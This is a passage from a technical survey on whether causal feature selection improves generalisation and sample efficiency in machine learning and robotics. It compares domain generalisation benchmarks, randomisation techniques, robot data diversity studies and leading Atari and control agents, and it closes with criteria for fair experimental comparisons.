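These are averages over random settings rather than tuned ones, which may hurt IRM in particular. Most of the gain comes from including the doubtful causes. Adding the remaining columns helps little and sometimes does slight harm. Compared with using every column, a selection that includes the doubtful causes therefore loses almost nothing here, while one that excludes them loses several points.

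The tabular result may not hold in reinforcement learning. Each row of a table includes the right answer, but an agent has to find its rewards by acting, and irrelevant inputs can stop it from ever finding them. Liu and colleagues' agent failed this way on Reacher until they filtered out the distractors.

### Methods built for new domains

Domain generalisation is supervised learning that trains on several domains in order to work in an unseen one. Its simplest baseline pools all the data and ignores which domain each example came from. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), no algorithm included in DomainBed, a widely used set of image tests, beat well-tuned pooled training by more than 1% on average in its creators' experiments. For PACS, one of these tests, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints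 accuracies of 85.5% for pooled training, 83.5% for IRM, and 83.7% for an adversarial method that, like Zhang and colleagues' encoder, trains features to hide the domain.

Specialised methods do slightly better in newer comparisons. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. For each method and dataset, they tried the default settings and ten random ones, and chose among them using only data from the training domains. The table gives accuracies in new domains, with video and sound as the inputs for the two action tasks. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the test domain itself.

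| Task | Pooled training | Adversarial method (JAT) | Best method | Trained on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, but five points on kitchen actions and eight on motor faults are worth having. However, no method kept its lead, and the one that came first on kitchen actions came last on motor faults, below pooled training. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no training objective that significantly beat the pooled baseline for recognising people's activities from smartphone sensors.

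Results differ when a benchmark contains a strong spurious feature. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports gains over ordinary training of 38.9 percentage points on Waterbirds, where the background is misleading, and 49.5 on CelebA, a face dataset. Its method also uses a few unlabelled examples from the test domain. Several methods that only match the distribution of inputs across domains did worse than ordinary training. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reversing a colour cue that had been 98% reliable cut an ordinary model's accuracy to 14%, while a model given only the shape stayed near 85%.

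So the possible gain depends on how badly ordinary training fails. Removing a shortcut can also make a model less accurate on ordinary data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), as the share of images with misleading features in fine-tuning grew, two vision-language models became more accurate on such images but less accurate on ordinary ones.

### Breaking the link by randomising it

In the room with the timer, the television shows the news whenever the target is on the left and, say, a cartoon whenever the target is on the right. Suppose a simulator instead picks the programme by coin flip in a fraction $q$ of the training episodes. The programme then matches the target's position in a fraction $1-q/2$ of all training episodes. At $q=1$ they match only half the time, so the television carries no information about the target, and an agent that relies on it earns less reward.

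The coin flip is an intervention that cuts the programme's link to the timer. Nobody has to estimate a causal graph. Four common techniques work this way to different degrees:

- **Random crops** shift or trim each stored image. They break links to exact pixel positions, but the target and the television move together in the picture, so the news remains as useful as before.
- **Overlays** blend an unrelated picture into the image. They weaken the link only if they make the programme hard to recognise.
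- **Domain randomisation** draws colours, lighting, backgrounds or physical properties afresh in a simulator, and could draw the programme too.
- **Procedural generation** uses a program to build new levels. It breaks only the links that the program varies, which is why an agent trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels could still run past the coin.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, make the causal reading explicit. They treat every training image as a separate object and create versions of it in imaginary domains by randomly altering the style of the network's features. They aim to change everything specific to the domain while leaving the causal feature unchanged. Cropping or restyling a stored image intervenes only on the picture the network receives, not on the room.

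The designer still has to know which features are safe to randomise. Random colours teach an agent to ignore the wallpaper, but they ruin a task in which it has to pick up the red block. Choosing to randomise a feature therefore means assuming that it has no direct causal effect on the reward. Causal methods try to learn from data whether such effects exist.

The amount of randomisation needed varies a lot. A little was enough in CoinRun, but the search agent's false cue lost its effect only when randomisation reduced the cue's reliability to 70%, which corresponds to $q=0.6$ in the timer room.

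Data augmentation alters stored images and so needs no extra interactions, which makes it a strong alternative to causal selection for improving sample efficiency. In Freed and colleagues' comparison, CURL, which trains an encoder to match different crops of the same image, did much better than DBC but worse than VIBES, although the three agents also differ in many other ways.

### More rooms or more demonstrations

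Robot experiments give the clearest evidence on varied data, because researchers can hold the number of demonstrations fixed and change only where they come from. Most of these robots learn by imitation, so researchers measure the amount of data in demonstrations rather than trial-and-error steps.

In *Real2Worlds2Real*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to build simulated worlds from images or video of real scenes, with varied objects, layouts and backgrounds. For a cup-stacking task, they kept the total at 1,000 demonstrations and varied the number of worlds from 10 to 1,000. Success in 100 unseen scenes rose consistently with the number of worlds, even at an average of one demonstration per world. When they added demonstrations to a fixed set of worlds, success rose at first and then levelled off.

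*HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarises a study by Lin and colleagues that used more than 40,000 demonstrations collected with hand-held grippers. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair. With 32 pairs, or about 1,600 demonstrations, a policy succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new environments.

Training on varied objects also helps. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) compared policies that were each trained on 2,000 episodes generated from the same human video. Including varied objects raised success on physical robots by 26 to 54 percentage points. In a coffee-machine task, a policy trained on a single pair of objects stayed at 36% to 38% success from 660 episodes onwards. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 policies on between 1 and 16 kinds of object and found steady but diminishing gains as variety increased. Using more kinds of object also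 reduced the number of demonstrations needed for each kind.

These experiments don't show why variety helps. It may break spurious links, or it may make it more likely that a training room resembles the test room. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites evidence of the second effect in image recognition, where large pretrained models often succeed on new domains because their training data already contained similar images.

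Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested the first explanation by studying Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many separately recorded datasets. Each dataset has its own rooms, camera angles and tasks, with little overlap between datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset, three policies trained on the collection tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different one.

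Their theory explains how separate datasets create a shortcut. Let $u$ be a relevant factor, such as the object, and $v$ an irrelevant one, such as the camera angle. Two datasets of equal size share no values of either factor, and within each dataset the factors are independent. Seeing the camera angle then identifies the dataset, which gives exactly one bit of information about the object. As a share of the average entropy of the two factors, this is

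$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ is the sum, over both datasets, of the entropies of $u$ and $v$. With one object and one angle in each dataset, $C=0$ and the share is 1. With four equally common objects and angles in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so $C=8$ and the share falls to one third. But the absolute amount is still one bit, because the angle still reveals the dataset. Variety within separate datasets dilutes the shortcut, and only overlap between them removes it.

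A test on a physical robot arm is consistent with this. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained policy on two tasks, each filmed from a different angle, and then swapped the angles. They also rated how strongly each policy's behavior depended on the camera angle, with 0 meaning not at all.

| Training data | Reliance on the shortcut | Success after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one angle each | 0.6 | 20% |
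| Plus a third task filmed from both angles | 0 | 75% |
| Plus synthetic views from the other angle | 0.15 | 55% |

The third task added demonstrations, so the comparison did not use equal numbers of them. The synthetic views nearly tripled the success rate without new demonstrations. Neither remedy involved labeling camera angle as irrelevant.

More varied data can also hurt performance. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. Success on new combinations of task and angle fell to zero, because the angle now identified the task exactly. In the bookshelf experiment, Agia improved a policy by deleting misleading demonstrations.

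A varied simulator also has to preserve the features that matter to the task. Gu and colleagues started with a policy that fitted a gear onto a board in 43.3% of 30 trials on the real robot. Refining it in their own simulation raised the success rate to 93.3%, compared with 86.7% for the same amount of refinement on the real robot. The policy refined in a rival system's simulation, where the gears had no teeth and the shaft spacing was inaccurate, ended at 40.0%. Building a good simulation can also take a lot of computation. Gu and colleagues' agent used 28.1 million tokens of text and code to build a single world for cutting a lemon, and 13.9 million after it had saved procedures from related tasks.

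### What the most sample-efficient agents use

If causal selection were an easy way to save data, the agents that lead sample-efficiency benchmarks should use it. One such benchmark, Atari 100K, allows 100,000 interactions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1.

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) builds on an agent called BBF, which combines a large network with many training updates per interaction, periodic resets of part of the network, weight decay and self-prediction. The paper replaces BBF's single network with five and averages the networks' value estimates, which reduces noise.

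| Agent | Parameters | Score | Computing time relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| One wider network | about 210 million | 0.72 | 14.0 |
| Five networks | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.1 |

The score is the average of the middle half of results across games and runs. The comparison with the wider network shows that size alone did not produce the gain. The ensemble beat BBF in 15 of the 26 games, and Feigenbaum and colleagues describe the overall improvement as modest. To save computing time, they ran all three agents with fewer updates per interaction than in BBF's best setting.

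For continuous control, Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, improved an agent that plans inside a learned model. On 14 simulated humanoid tasks and 28 from the DeepMind Control Suite, their version reached its predecessor's final performance with 57% fewer steps. A predecessor that took 500,000 steps would thus need only 215,000. Evers and colleagues credit three changes to the planner:

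- It averages estimates of the return that look different distances ahead, so one bad long-range estimate matters less.
- It averages the predictions of several dynamics models, which makes it harder to exploit an error in any one of them.
- In tasks that can end early, it avoids training the policy on plans whose value is very uncertain.

Neither agent includes a causal graph, a mask or a test for controllable features. Both learn to predict their own future features, and Evers and colleagues' agent also predicts reward. In Luo and colleagues' study, the same losses accounted for much of the success of DeepMDP with layer normalisation. These losses favor some of the features that a causal method would select, but don't label them as causes.

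Causal selection has little chance to help on these benchmarks, however. Agents train and test in the same game or simulator, usually without added distractors, so a spurious feature that works in training also works in the test. The absence of causal methods from the top of such rankings shows that the leading gains in ordinary sample efficiency came from other methods, but it is little evidence about how well causal methods transfer.

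### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test would give every agent the same total number of interactions, including those used to find a graph, estimate change variables or test which features respond to actions. It would record how many interactions each agent needed to reach a fixed return, separately for the training environments and for new ones. The published results for CDL and DSAP don't meet this standard.

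The agents also need the same network, normalisation and tuning effort. To test its own contribution, *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) uses the same optimiser, replay method and other unrelated choices as its rivals. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) uses the same settings for all 73 of its tasks, which leaves less room to tune for each task by hand. A causal method's thresholds should also come from training data alone, which was not the case for CDL.

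An experiment that switches off the causal component should keep everything else the same. The control for a causal mask is therefore a wrong mask with the same number of arrows, and the control for added variables is an ordinary network of the same size, like the wider network in Feigenbaum and colleagues' experiment.

An oracle agent, which receives exactly the right features, shows how much feature selection could help. If it learns no faster than an agent with all the inputs, as on the walking task with few distractors in Liu and colleagues' study, a better selection method can't help much. If it learns much faster than an agent using a causal method, the method is selecting features poorly. Good evidence for selection would be a causal method that nearly matches the oracle when both learn faster than the agent with all the inputs.

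The distractors should come from someone other than the method's designers. Random numbers appended to a list of sensors suit a method that selects from lists, and coloured rectangles at the edge of an image suit one that removes whatever the agent can't move. The link between camera angle and task in Open X-Embodiment is a better test because it arose unplanned from the way separate laboratories recorded their robots. A test should also include an exogenous feature that matters, like the moving target, since otherwise a method can discard too much without scoring worse.

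Finally, the experiment should vary the training data as well as the method. On the workbench, ordinary and causal agents could each train for 500,000 interactions in two ways, with 100,000 in each of 5 rooms or 1,000 in each of 500. Suppose that causal selection raised the return in new rooms from 300 to 500 after training in 5 rooms, but only from 600 to 610 after training in 500. It would then substitute for variety, which would be valuable to someone with access to only a few rooms. If it added 200 in both cases, it would provide a benefit that variety doesn't. The robot-data studies vary the rooms but don't include a causal agent, and most tests of causal agents keep the set of training environments fixed.
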